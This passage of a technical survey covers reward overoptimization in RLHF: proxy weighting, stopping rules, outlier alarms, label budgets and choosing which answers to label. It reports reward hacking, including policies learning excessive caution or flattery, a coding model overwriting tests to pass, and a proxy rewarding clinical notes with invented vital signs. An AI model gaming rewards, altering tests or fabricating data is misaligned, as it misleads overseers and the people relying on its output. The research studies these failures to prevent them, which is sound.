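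With more models, the method takes a weighted sum of their scores. This is a *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*, or SLOP. A score can be a reward model's output or the log-probability that another language model gives the answer.

To calibrate the weights, the developer draws n answers to each of k prompts from the reference policy and gets a gold reward for each answer. A formula gives the probability of selecting each stored answer under any set of weights, which is then used to calculate the average gold reward. The algorithm adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise that average, using 500 steps in the experiments. The developer doesn't have to retrain a language model and can reuse the same gold rewards for every set of weights. The weights can grow without limit when a scorer is right on every calibration prompt, so one experiment used a small penalty to prevent this.

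The first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. The team paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 63.4% when sampled, with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. They calibrated α and β on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041. When the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best β became negative because the proxy's choice was a sign of a wrong answer. If β could not be negative, the method ignored the proxy instead.

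A negative weight can help when optimizing a proxy lowers the true reward from the start. In a small exact model by Wahi, optimizing one proxy raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. Optimizing a second proxy, whose largest error is on an answer that is already common, lowers the true reward immediately.

The other experiment used grade-school math problems from GSM8K. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and all four models scored the answers. The team again used 200 problems for calibration and the other 1,119 for the test. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The SLOP column is for the version that always picks the highest-scoring answer.

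| Model writing the answers | One sampled answer | Best-of-n with the best scorer | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration improved on best-of-n by up to 3.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement over a single answer came from choosing among many answers, which best-of-n also does. When the two weakest models wrote the answers, SLOP weighted the scores from Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model, far more heavily than any others.

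Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of combining scorers. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino analyse questions with two possible answers, assuming that the scorers' errors are normally distributed. By their formula, four scorers that are each right 84% of the time are together right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but 90% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more such correlated scorers can't raise the accuracy above about 92%.

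The same analysis shows that a negative weight doesn't always mean that a proxy is worse than guessing. If one scorer is right 84% of the time, another is right 62% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are in the ratio 0.85 to −0.20. The second scorer's weight is negative because subtracting its score cancels some of the error it shares with the first, which helps more than adding the information in its score would.

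These are proof-of-concept experiments, run on one desktop computer. The team gave the artificial proxy a fixed error rate, so the first experiment doesn't test for errors that become important only under strong optimization. Both tasks also have answer keys, so the experiments don't show how much work labelling can take. The 200 calibration problems in GSM8K, with up to 200 answers each, involve as many as 40,000 gold rewards. A program can compare those answers with the key, but for open-ended writing, people would have to read each answer.

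Methods that change the weights without true labels avoid the work of checking the true reward, but they cannot find a proxy point. *SAW* (2026), for example, sets each reward's weight from its standard deviation divided by its mean in the current batch. This may help balance several rewards, but these statistics come only from the proxies and may not change when the true reward starts to fall.

SLOP calibrates weights, but a developer could convert them into thresholds. With a single proxy and α fixed at 1, the calibrated β implies an average proxy reward, which could serve as the initial value of θ for training. The developer would still need true labels during training, because a trained policy can produce answers that aren't in the stored set.

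## When should training stop instead?

A developer who is already measuring the true reward during training to find a threshold could instead use *early stopping*, which is simpler because it needs no threshold or multiplier. The developer saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at each measurement, ends training once the true reward has started to fall, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest measured true reward.

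Stopping also means the developer deploys the same policy they checked. A capped policy keeps changing after its average proxy reward reaches the threshold, and in the Alpaca-7B experiment the gold reward kept changing with it.

The drawback appears when several proxies fail at different values. Suppose again that training raises two proxies by x and y, and that the true reward is 2 − (x − 1)² − (y − 1)². If x rises twice as fast as y, the best time to stop is when x is 1.2 and y is 0.6. The true reward is then 1.8, with the first proxy already too high and the second still too low. If x rises four times as fast, stopping at the best time gives only 1.47. A threshold of 1 on each proxy would give the maximum of 2. Reweighting the proxies could make both reach 1 together, but the developer would first have to find the right weights.

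With a single proxy this problem disappears, and what remains is recognising the right moment.

### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule from a limit, known in advance, on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ. The rule uses no true-reward checks during training.

They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

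η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t

The discount γ is between 0 and 1. A policy's value is the sum of η(s, a) × reward(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the occupancy measure η. The occupancy measures of all policies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a policy that never randomises. A reward is a direction in this space, and maximising it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope.

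For a task with one state and one step, the occupancy measure is the list of action probabilities. Suppose a model can refuse a question, answer briefly or answer at length. The proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 3 and 2, so the proxy overrates long answers. The possible policies form a triangle. Training starts with all three answers equally likely and follows *steepest ascent*, always moving in the direction that gains the most proxy reward per unit of distance.

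| Point on the path | Refuse | Brief | Long | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

At first, training can move the policy directly along the proxy's direction, mostly by reducing refusals. This also raises the true reward, because its direction is 38° from the proxy's and any angle below 90° would be enough. Once the policy no longer refuses, it is on an edge of the triangle and can only trade brief answers for long ones, which raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

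In larger problems, the path meets many boundaries, and each one can turn it further from the proxy's direction. Any turn may start a decline in the true reward, though Karwowski and colleagues show paths on which the true reward keeps rising. They also prove that along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. Steps therefore become less aligned with the proxy as the path turns, which explains why declines are more likely late in training.

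### When to stop on the path

Let φ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. A step lowers the true reward if the two are more than 90° apart. If the step is within 90° − φ of the proxy's direction, no true reward within φ of the proxy can fall. The cosine of 90° − φ is sin φ, which gives the rule. Stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin φ × length of the proxy vector

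Before taking this length, the developer removes any part of the proxy that adds the same amount for every policy. In the example, subtracting the average of 0, 2 and 3 leaves a vector of length 2.16. With φ = 38°, the limit is 0.62 × 2.16 = 1.34. Training continues along the first segment because the proxy reward rises by 2.16 per unit of distance, which is above the limit. It stops at the edge, where the true reward is highest, because the proxy reward would rise by only 0.71 per unit along the second segment.

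(The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, so in this example it would stop before the first step. The corollary in the text has it right. The theorem also allows angles up to 180°, but the rule only makes sense up to 90°, since the sine gets smaller again beyond that.)

The rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst case over all true rewards of a given size within an angle φ of the proxy, provided the gain per unit of distance never increases, as on a path of steepest ascent. This choice can be very cautious. Suppose the true reward were instead 0, 1 and 3, only 22° from the proxy. Stopping at the edge would give 2.2, while training to the end would give 3. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only the proxy and φ.

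Setting φ too small removes the protection. In the original example, a developer who believed that the angle was at most 15° would use a limit of 0.56. The second segment exceeds that limit, so training would run to the end and the true reward would fall to 2. Karwowski and colleagues warn that in the worst case the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Setting φ too large is safer, because it only makes training stop too early.

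Another result in the same paper replaces stopping with a penalty on movement at right angles to the proxy's direction. The penalty rate grows with tan φ. This method finds the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not just those on one path. In the example, it picks the same point on the edge.

### What caution cost

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. For each task they drew a random true reward and another random reward, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They trained on each proxy at increasing optimization pressure.

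The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. The drop tended to be larger when the angle was larger, but did not depend noticeably on the number of states. When the stopping rule was used with the correct angle, the true reward never fell in the cases with usable results. Numerical problems left 320 cases without one.

The protection was expensive. The table shows the percentage of true reward lost by stopping, rounded across two training methods that gave similar results.

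| Task | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44 | 43 |
| Grid with a safe path | 41 | 37 |
| Plain grid | 30 | 21 |
| Tree | 21 | 9 |
| Random process | 10 | 0.1 |

The average loss, weighted by the number of cases, was about 26%. Stopping sometimes helped a lot, with a gain of 62% in the best case, but about four cases in five had no decline to prevent. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

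The team had both rewards, so these experiments also used the exact angle in the rule. The team suggests that a developer could estimate the angle from how the proxy was learned, or directly from expert judgements. The distance between policies is also hard to measure. Estimating an occupancy measure by running the policy takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results even in moderately large problems, and for a language model every possible beginning of a text is a separate state.

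The angle may be the wrong measure for language models. In the report's original example with answers A, B and C, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 120°, so the rule would permit no training. Yet under the exponential tilt, the true reward rises from 0.28 to 0.50 before it falls. The angle gives C, the confidently wrong answer, as much weight as the others, although the reference policy produces it only 1% of the time. For a language model, the angle would cover every possible text, so it would depend mostly on texts the model never writes.

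KL divergence is an easier distance to measure. But if training follows an exponential tilt, stopping when the proxy gain per unit of divergence falls to a set value gives the same policy as a KL penalty with that value as its weight. A KL penalty carries no guarantee about the true reward.

### Buying information when it matters

In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues turn the stopping rule into a rule for when to ask about the true reward. Training proceeds as long as the next step is an improvement under every possible true reward within φ of the proxy. Otherwise, training pauses while the developer obtains better proxies, each with a smaller φ, and resumes once the next step is safe.

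In the refuse-brief-long example, the first segment needs no further information, because every true reward within 38° of the proxy favours fewer refusals. Whether long answers are better than brief ones matters only at the edge. If new labels produced a proxy close to the true reward, training would turn towards brief answers and end with a true reward near 3, instead of stopping at 2.4.

The team proves that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of requests, provided that φ shrinks towards zero and is a valid bound each time. They did not test the procedure. For a language model, each request would mean collecting labels, retraining the reward model and proving a new bound on its error, and nobody has a practical way to prove such a bound. The timing of the requests is still a useful idea, because labels collected early may answer questions that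 training has not reached.

### Stopping after two falls

Most developers would use a simpler rule: score the policy on held-out tasks at intervals and stop when the score declines. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied such a rule for computing clusters that run many training jobs at once. When a job's score falls at two consecutive evaluations, the system ends the job, frees its chips and keeps the best checkpoint.

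They tested this in a simulator, without training any models. Of the 200 simulated jobs, 80% were RLHF runs. In 60% of those runs, the simulator generated a held-out score that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other RLHF runs, the score kept rising apart from noise. Checks came after every 15% of training.

In the table, precision is the percentage of stopped runs that were overoptimizing, recall is the percentage of overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped, and the last column is the percentage of healthy runs that it stopped.

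| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive falls in the held-out score | 98.3 | 99.3 | 1.5 |
| 65% of the way through training | 57.1 | 100 | 64.5 |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0 | 38.3 | 24.7 |

The reported false-alarm rates seem too low. Zhang and colleagues describe them as rates among healthy RLHF runs, but the second rule stops every RLHF run, so its rate should be 100%. The reported 64.5% makes sense if the healthy group also includes other kinds of training job, which that rule never stops. In that case, the two-fall rule's rate among healthy RLHF runs alone would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

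The larger limitation is that the simulator's curves were built to peak once and then fall, which is the pattern the rule detects. High recall was therefore likely, and no curve showed the true reward dipping and later recovering. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

They did vary the noise in the scores. Here the noise is the standard deviation of the random error in each score.

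| Noise | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.08 | 85.3 | 77.4 | 11.6 |
| 0.12 | 81.1 | 69.6 | 14.0 |

The main results lie between the first two rows of the table. With human judges who accept about half of the answers, 100 judgements per check again give noise of 0.05. Reducing the noise to 0.03 takes about 280 judgements, while 17 judgements give noise of 0.12. So a developer using human judges could easily have noise in the range covered by the lower half of the table. The simulated errors were also independent from one check to the next, and Zhang and colleagues expect more false alarms if errors are correlated or occasionally very large.

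### How often to check

Checking more often lets the rule stop sooner. In the simulator, checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with 10% for checks after every 15% and under 1% for checks after every 30%. The 30% interval saved so little because its checks come at 30%, 60% and 90% of training. If the score peaks between checks, the first fall can appear as late as 90%, and the run is nearly over before a second could appear.

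However, some of the 24% saving must have come from stopping runs that were still improving. The runs that overoptimized made up 60% of the RLHF runs and peaked 65% of the way through on average, so stopping each one at its peak would have saved at most about 21%. Zhang and colleagues do not report precision or false alarms for the different intervals, so their results do not establish that frequent checks are better overall.

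Frequent checks cause false alarms because the policy improves less between them, so noise can more easily reverse the order of two scores. If the true reward is not changing, three successive scores will be in falling order one time in six. The chance of two successive falls somewhere in the run is about 52% over six checks and about 97% over twenty. Stopping on a real plateau does no harm, but a slowly improving run would trigger the rule almost as often.

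Requiring more falls before stopping works poorly when checks are far apart. With checks every 15%, a rule that stopped at the first fall ended 127 jobs, at least 30 of which must have been healthy. Requiring two falls ended 93 jobs, three ended 57, and four ended only 2, because few jobs had time for four falls after their peak. A developer could instead check often but require a fall larger than the noise, or compare averages of several checks. A formal test would also need to correct for the number of checks.

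The resources each check needs also matter. Each check in the simulator took a few minutes of chip time, so Zhang and colleagues could argue that frequent checks make up for the time they take. If each check needs 100 human judgements, going from six checks to twenty would add 1,400 judgements per run.

### Going back to a checkpoint

When the score has fallen twice, the best checkpoint is usually two checks old. With checks every 15% of a full run, the developer discards training equal to 30% of a full run.

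A developer who saves every checkpoint could instead train to the end and pick the best one. If the true reward peaks only once, this gives the same policy as stopping at the peak. It also avoids stopping because of a false alarm or missing a later recovery. Stopping early then only saves computation, unless the later policies are dangerous to run.

False alarms do more damage when they end training, since the best checkpoint so far may be much worse than what further training would have produced. Pausing the run is therefore safer than ending it. The developer can score the last few checkpoints again with fresh labels and resume training if the decline disappears. Resuming only requires saving the optimizer's state with the policy.

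If the decline is real, resuming from the best checkpoint with the same rewards will probably cause it again. If there are several proxies, the developer could return to that checkpoint, cap the proxy that caused the decline at its value there, and keep training on the others. But a fall in the true reward does not show which proxy caused it. To find out, the developer would need to do separate runs or compare how the answers changed.

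Stopping and capping work well together because a cap limits each proxy separately, and held-out checks can catch a capped policy that gets worse anyway. Zhang and colleagues also present their stopping rule as a complement to constrained training.

### Alarms without true labels

True labels are expensive, so a warning of overoptimization that does not use them would help. Training loss is a poor choice because, in the simulator, it levelled off the same way whether or not a run was overoptimizing. That is why the rule based on it did so badly.

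Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look inside the reward model instead. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers before scoring it. It is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. The alarm works in four steps.

1. Collect these lists for answers from the reference policy and from the policy in training.
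2. For each of the new answers, calculate the *Mahalanobis distance* from the average reference answer. This is a distance that counts a deviation as larger in directions where reference answers vary little.
3. Calculate how likely a reference answer would be to lie at least that far out, assuming that reference answers are normally distributed.
4. Report the share of new answers for which this probability is below 1%.

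With two numbers per answer, the alarm would flag any answer more than about 3.03 units away. Miao and colleagues call the flagged share the Mahalanobis outlier probability, and it should be about 1% if the policy hasn't changed. It may start higher because they discard extreme reference answers to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution, which also reduces the measured spread.

In experiments with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when the policy trained against a standard reward model. The team had no gold reward, so they asked GPT-4 to identify answers with known forms of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, repetition or missing the point. These answers were consistently outliers. GPT-4 also preferred the policy's answers less often late in training. These results are evidence that the alarm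 detects familiar failures, but they provide little evidence about failures that GPT-4 was not told to look for or would not recognise.

The alarm also depends on the special reward model, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. The team proposes using the share of flagged answers to decide when to stop training early, but that share measures how unusual the answers are, not how good they are. The alarm could go off for a policy that has learned to give unusually good answers and might miss one that flatters users in an ordinary way.

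Even a perfect detector of one kind of bad answer could not find the proxy point. In the original three-answer example, an alarm that flagged every C and nothing else would flag 5% of answers at pressure 1, 10% at pressure 1.6 and 16% at pressure 2. The policy's true reward peaks when about 10% of answers are flagged, but the alarm gives no sign of this. If C had a true reward of 0.5 instead of −1, the policy's true reward would keep rising until C made up about 30% of answers. The policy and the alarm would still be the same at every pressure, so only true labels could distinguish the two cases.

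An alarm can still help a developer decide when to collect those labels. A sudden rise in outliers is a good reason to check the true reward ahead of schedule, but the absence of a rise doesn't justify skipping a scheduled check.

Some methods keep training and use a detector to change the reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one policy to find exploits in a reward model and a second model to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. During RLHF, the second model reduces the reward for suspicious answers. One option in *IR³* (2026) uses a multiplier to keep an estimated hacking component of the reward under a ceiling. Miao and colleagues also use their distance as a penalty in training. A detector used this way may become less useful as an alarm, because training then favours answers it does not flag.

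Even accurate labels may not prevent hacking if they cover too little. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports coding experiments in which a model could cheat by overwriting the tests. The researchers removed every answer that the true label identified as a hack, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. The label counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and lacked a full correct solution. Correct answers that also tried to overwrite the tests stayed in the training data, so training continued to reinforce the attempt.

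## How many true labels does a limit need, and on which outputs?

Moskovitz and colleagues do not say how many true labels their method needs. Their procedure collects K measurements in each search run, but they give no value for K. Their gold reward was a formula, so scoring ten thousand replies took little more work than scoring ten. The search that moves the thresholds fit only about eight full-length trials, so there were few rounds of checks, but each round could contain any number of labels.

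Other experiments on overoptimization used gold models, simulations or answer keys for their true rewards, so there was little reason to keep the number of labels small. This applies even to experiments that report the number, such as the SLOP experiment on grade-school mathematics.

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that a developer with enough resources could occasionally pause training and ask human evaluators to judge the model's outputs. The number of judgements needed at each pause would depend on what the developer wants to find out.

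### Three tests on the three-answer example

No published study gives the figures below. They are calculated here from the three-answer example, in which A is curt, B is good and C is confidently wrong, and the true reward peaks near an optimization pressure of 1.6. Each test is one-sided, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To compare the average true rewards of two policies, the developer needs

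labels per policy = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (variance of R under one policy + variance of R under the other) / (difference in averages)²

The two constants come from the normal distribution, 1.645 for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%, and the square of their sum is 6.18. At pressures 1.6 and 3, the variances are 0.46 and 0.91 and the averages differ by 0.33, so the formula gives 6.18 × 1.36 / 0.109, or about 77.

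| What the developer wants to know | Test | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the policy at pressure 3 worse than the one at 1.6? | Compare averages | 77 per policy |
| Is the policy at pressure 2 worse than the one at 1.6? | Compare averages | 7,600 per policy |
| Has the policy at pressure 2 passed the peak? | Is the covariance of r and R negative? | 130 in total |

The third test uses the covariance condition. More pressure lowers the true reward whenever its covariance with the proxy reward is negative. For each labelled answer, the developer subtracts the average true reward from the answer's true reward, does the same for the proxy reward, and multiplies the two differences. At pressure 2, these products have a mean of −0.14 and a variance of 0.40.

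The second and third tests both concern the policy at pressure 2, but comparing averages takes more than a hundred times as many labels as testing the sign of the slope, because a smooth peak is nearly flat at the top. If training overshoots the peak by a small error e, the true reward falls by roughly k × e², where k depends on how sharp the peak is. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows as 1 divided by the square of that difference, so comparing averages takes a number proportional to 1/e⁴. The slope at the same point is −2k × e, so testing its sign takes a number proportional to 1/e².

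The example follows this pattern closely. The exact peak is at pressure 1.57, so pressure 2 is 0.43 past it. At pressure 1.785, half as far past the peak, comparing the policy with the one at the peak would take about 125,000 labels per policy, 17 times as many as at pressure 2. The covariance test would take about 570 labels, 4.4 times as many as at pressure 2.

At that point the policy has lost only 0.007 of true reward, so finding the best threshold exactly would gain almost nothing and may not be worth even 570 labels. About 150 labels across two policies are enough to avoid the collapse at pressure 3, which loses 0.33.

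### What the figures assume

The calculation assumes that labels are independent and free of error, that the normal approximation holds, and that the developer knows the variances and the size of the difference when planning the test. Human error raises the number of labels each test needs. If each judgement had random error with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the gap between a good answer and a curt one, the tests would need about 190, 22,500 and 240 labels.

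The calculation also treats every answer as new, because a language model rarely writes the same long answer twice. Taken literally, the example has only three answers, so one label for each would be enough, but a developer cannot count on answers repeating.

The covariance test shows whether true reward is rising or falling, but not how much the policy has already lost, and it cannot detect a second peak further on. It also assumes the policy moves along the exponential tilt, which real training follows only roughly. With 80% power, the test will miss one real overshoot in five, so a result that isn't significant does not show that the policy is still short of the peak.

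With many questions, the developer needs the covariance within each question. This takes only one label per question, because proxy scores are easy to get. The developer can score many answers to a question with the proxy, average the scores, and multiply the true reward of one labelled answer by its proxy score minus that average. The mean of these products over many questions estimates the average within-question covariance.

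### Using the proxy to reduce noise

Free proxy scores can also make each label more informative. Suppose that the labelled answers happen to have higher proxy rewards than the policy's answers usually do. If the proxy predicts the true reward, their average true reward is probably too high as well, and the developer can correct for it:

estimate = average R of labelled answers + w × (average r of all answers − average r of labelled answers)

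Statisticians call r a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that is correlated with the one they want to measure. When the control variate is a model's predictions, the method is called *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For any fixed weight w, a bad proxy can add noise to the estimate, but the estimate is still right on average because the two proxy averages in brackets estimate the same number.

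Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculate how much this reduces the number of labels needed. When unlabelled answers are plentiful, the best weight is Cov(R, r)/Var(r), and the number of labels needed falls to about 1 − ρ² times the usual number, where ρ is the correlation between r and R. For example, if ρ² is 0.5, about half as many labels are needed.

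In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive the same rule for comparing two systems. Both systems answer the same inputs, and the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. Because the correlation is squared, a negative correlation saves as many labels as an equally strong positive one. They developed the method for machine translation and tested it on six datasets from WMT, an annual translation competition.

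A developer comparing two checkpoints should therefore check how well the proxy predicts which checkpoint's answer is better on each question. Chen and colleagues point out that this correlation can be high even when the proxy is a mediocre predictor of answer quality within each system, and low when it is a good one.

### The saving disappears at the peak

The best weight, Cov(R, r)/Var(r), is also the slope of average true reward against average proxy reward. Where average true reward peaks, this slope is zero, so the proxy gets no weight and using it saves no labels. In the three-answer example, the saving in labels changes with pressure as follows.

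| Optimization pressure | Correlation of r and R | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 1.57 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −0.31 | 9% |
| 3 | −0.78 | 60% |

The saving is large at the start, where the developer has little reason to worry, and at pressure 3, where the proxy has become a reliable sign of bad answers. Distinguishing pressure 1.6 from 3 would take 46 labels per policy instead of 77, but distinguishing 1.6 from 2 would still take about 7,200, down from 7,600.

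The proxy can still help near the peak. If the developer labels answers to many questions, some of the noise comes from differences in how hard the questions are, and the proxy may predict those differences even when it can't rank the answers to any one question. Comparing both policies on the same questions removes much of this noise without the proxy.

The proxy can also reduce the number of labels the covariance test needs. The figure of 130 is for an ordinary sample covariance, calculated from the labelled answers alone. If the developer knows the proxy's average from unlabelled answers, they can subtract any constant from the true rewards without changing the expected result, and some constants leave much less noise. The test needs about 50 labels if nothing is subtracted and about 24 with the best constant, −0.48. However, the developer would have to estimate that constant, and 24 answers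 would include only about four examples of C, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

The third way is to replace the straight line with a curve. Chen and colleagues note that the most efficient correction uses the average true reward at each level of proxy reward, which need not rise steadily with the proxy. In the example, proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 go with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The linear correlation is zero at the peak, but a developer who knew this curve could predict every true reward. If both rewards are pass/fail, the proxy has only two levels, and a curve can't improve on the line.

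### How much current judges save

Current judges save fewer labels than the correlation of 0.80 would suggest. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, agreed with human votes between pairs of chatbot answers 68.34% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that each side wins half of the votes, this is a correlation of 0.37, which would save about 13% of the labels. Those were ordinary chatbot answers, and the judge would probably agree with people less often on answers from a policy trained against it.

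The method has to estimate its weight from the labels, which can make the results look more certain than they are when there are few labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) had at most 40 human labels for each task and reports that tuning the weight on so few made the estimated variance too small. It fixed the weight at 1 instead. Near a peak, however, a weight of 1 can increase the number of labels needed. At pressure 1.57 in the three-answer example, the increase would be about 80%, because a weight of 1 adds the proxy's variation without cancelling any of the true reward's.

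During training, the proxy must not have learned from the same labels that correct it. A developer who retrains the reward model on the labels therefore needs fresh ones for measurement, or has to split them so that no label corrects a model trained on it. Most versions of the method also assume that the developer chose what to label without looking at earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) observes. Collecting extra labels after a suspicious result breaks that assumption. Newer versions allow for such choices, including that paper's method for ranking language models.

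### Whose answers should people label?

The simplest way to measure a policy's average true reward is to label its own answers. A developer might instead reuse old labels from the reference policy, weighting each answer by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. In the three-answer example, C is 16 times as likely at pressure 2 as under the reference, so the few labels on C dominate the result. Testing the covariance with reused labels takes about 1,900 labels instead of 130.

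Labels on answers from an overtrained policy are more useful. The same test of the policy at pressure 2 takes about 86 labels when the answers come from the policy at pressure 3, fewer than when they come from the pressure-2 policy itself, because C accounts for most of the noise and the overtrained policy produces C more often. For long texts, however, the probability ratios can be so extreme that a few answers get nearly all the weight.

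Labels can also improve the proxy, by showing where it is wrong before a policy trains on it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which answers to label for this purpose. In their setup, a developer labels a few answers, uses the labels to repair the proxy, and then trains the reference policy against the repaired proxy.

Developers often label answers from the reference policy, but this fails when the proxy overrates answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the three-answer example, a hundred labeled answers from the reference policy have a 37% chance of including no C. The proxy is right about A and B, so without a C the labels show no error. Ten labeled answers from the policy at pressure 3 would have less than a 1% chance of including no C.

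Dandapanthula and colleagues make this precise with a bound on *regret*, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the one that training on the true reward would have produced. They count a policy's performance as its true reward minus its KL divergence divided by the optimization pressure β, and prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of (true reward − repaired proxy)

The variance is over the distribution that the labelled answers come from. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under any policy that training might produce to its probability of being picked for labelling. If the developer labels reference answers and training might produce the policy at pressure 3, the factor is at least 0.38/0.01, or 38.

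### The envelope

The developer doesn't know which policy training will produce, because that depends on the true reward and on the repair. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both the true reward and the repaired proxy are fairly close to the current proxy. For each answer, they take the highest probability that any policy trained on such a reward would give it. These maxima form the *envelope*, and dividing them by their sum Z gives a distribution to draw answers from.

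Sampling from the envelope gives the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor, by an older theorem of Shtarkov's from information theory. The average ratio is Z for any distribution that covers all the answers, and the largest ratio can't be smaller than the average. Sampling from the envelope makes every ratio equal to Z, so the largest ratio equals this minimum.

The envelope has a simple formula. Let p be an answer's probability under the policy trained against the current, unrepaired proxy. The highest probability that the answer could get is

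p / (p + (1 − p) × exp(−βσ)), where σ is the smaller of M/√(p(1 − p)) and S

M limits the typical size of the proxy's error, and S limits how much the error can differ between two answers. The worst case for an answer is a reward that is σ higher than the proxy on that answer and equal to it on all others.

In the three-answer example at pressure 3, M = 1.5 and S = 3 are just large enough to cover the proxy's actual error on C. The smaller limits in the last row, M = 0.5 and S = 1, would be large enough only for a more accurate proxy.

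| Source of the labelled answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Policy trained against the proxy | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Envelope, M = 1.5 and S = 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Envelope, M = 0.5 and S = 1 | 24% | 39% | 37% |

The envelope starts from the policy trained against the proxy and gives more weight to answers that this policy rarely produces. It can therefore also find good answers that the proxy underrates and that training against the proxy would have made rare.

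To draw from the envelope, the developer samples answers from the trained policy and accepts each one with a probability that is higher for rarer answers. This needs the probability of each answer, but no labels or further training. S is needed in practice because without that limit, the envelope would spread almost evenly over the rare texts, and most possible texts are gibberish. Even with S, accepting a single answer would have taken about 240,000 draws in one small simulation and 13 million in another. The alternative is to train a policy on the proxy plus a bonus for rare answers. This worked in problems small enough to list every answer, but the team has not shown that it works for a language model writing free text.

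Either way, the developer first has to do an extra training run against a proxy that may be wrong, deliberately producing a policy that exploits the proxy's flaws.

The theory assumes that the true reward is close to the proxy, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge usually can't be checked. The envelope minimises only the coverage factor. It may increase the variance in the bound because it contains more of the answers that the proxy misjudges.

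They do prove a stronger result for a simple case with one good answer and K bad ones, where the reference policy gives a bad answer with total probability ε. The proxy overrates all the bad answers equally, and each label corrects the proxy only on the answer labelled. Correcting every bad answer then takes on the order of (K/ε) × log K labels when answers are sampled from the reference policy, and on the order of K × log K when they are sampled from the envelope. No other distribution can improve on that order. If bad answers have a total probability of 3%, the envelope needs roughly a thirtieth as many labels as the reference policy.

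Harmless rare answers reduce this advantage, because the envelope cannot distinguish them from harmful ones until someone labels them. In simulations with four bad answers, 16 labels removed more than 90% of the regret when there was one good answer, but the same reduction took up to 128 labels when there were thirteen. A language model has a vast number of harmless rare answers, so the method depends on each label correcting the proxy on many similar answers.

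### Eight labels on clinical notes

The first experiment tests whether that can happen. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The proxy was a larger Qwen model that scored how complete each note was. It gave credit for recorded vital signs, whether or not anyone had measured them. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the proxy gave full marks to a note with invented figures for blood pressure (120/80), heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen.

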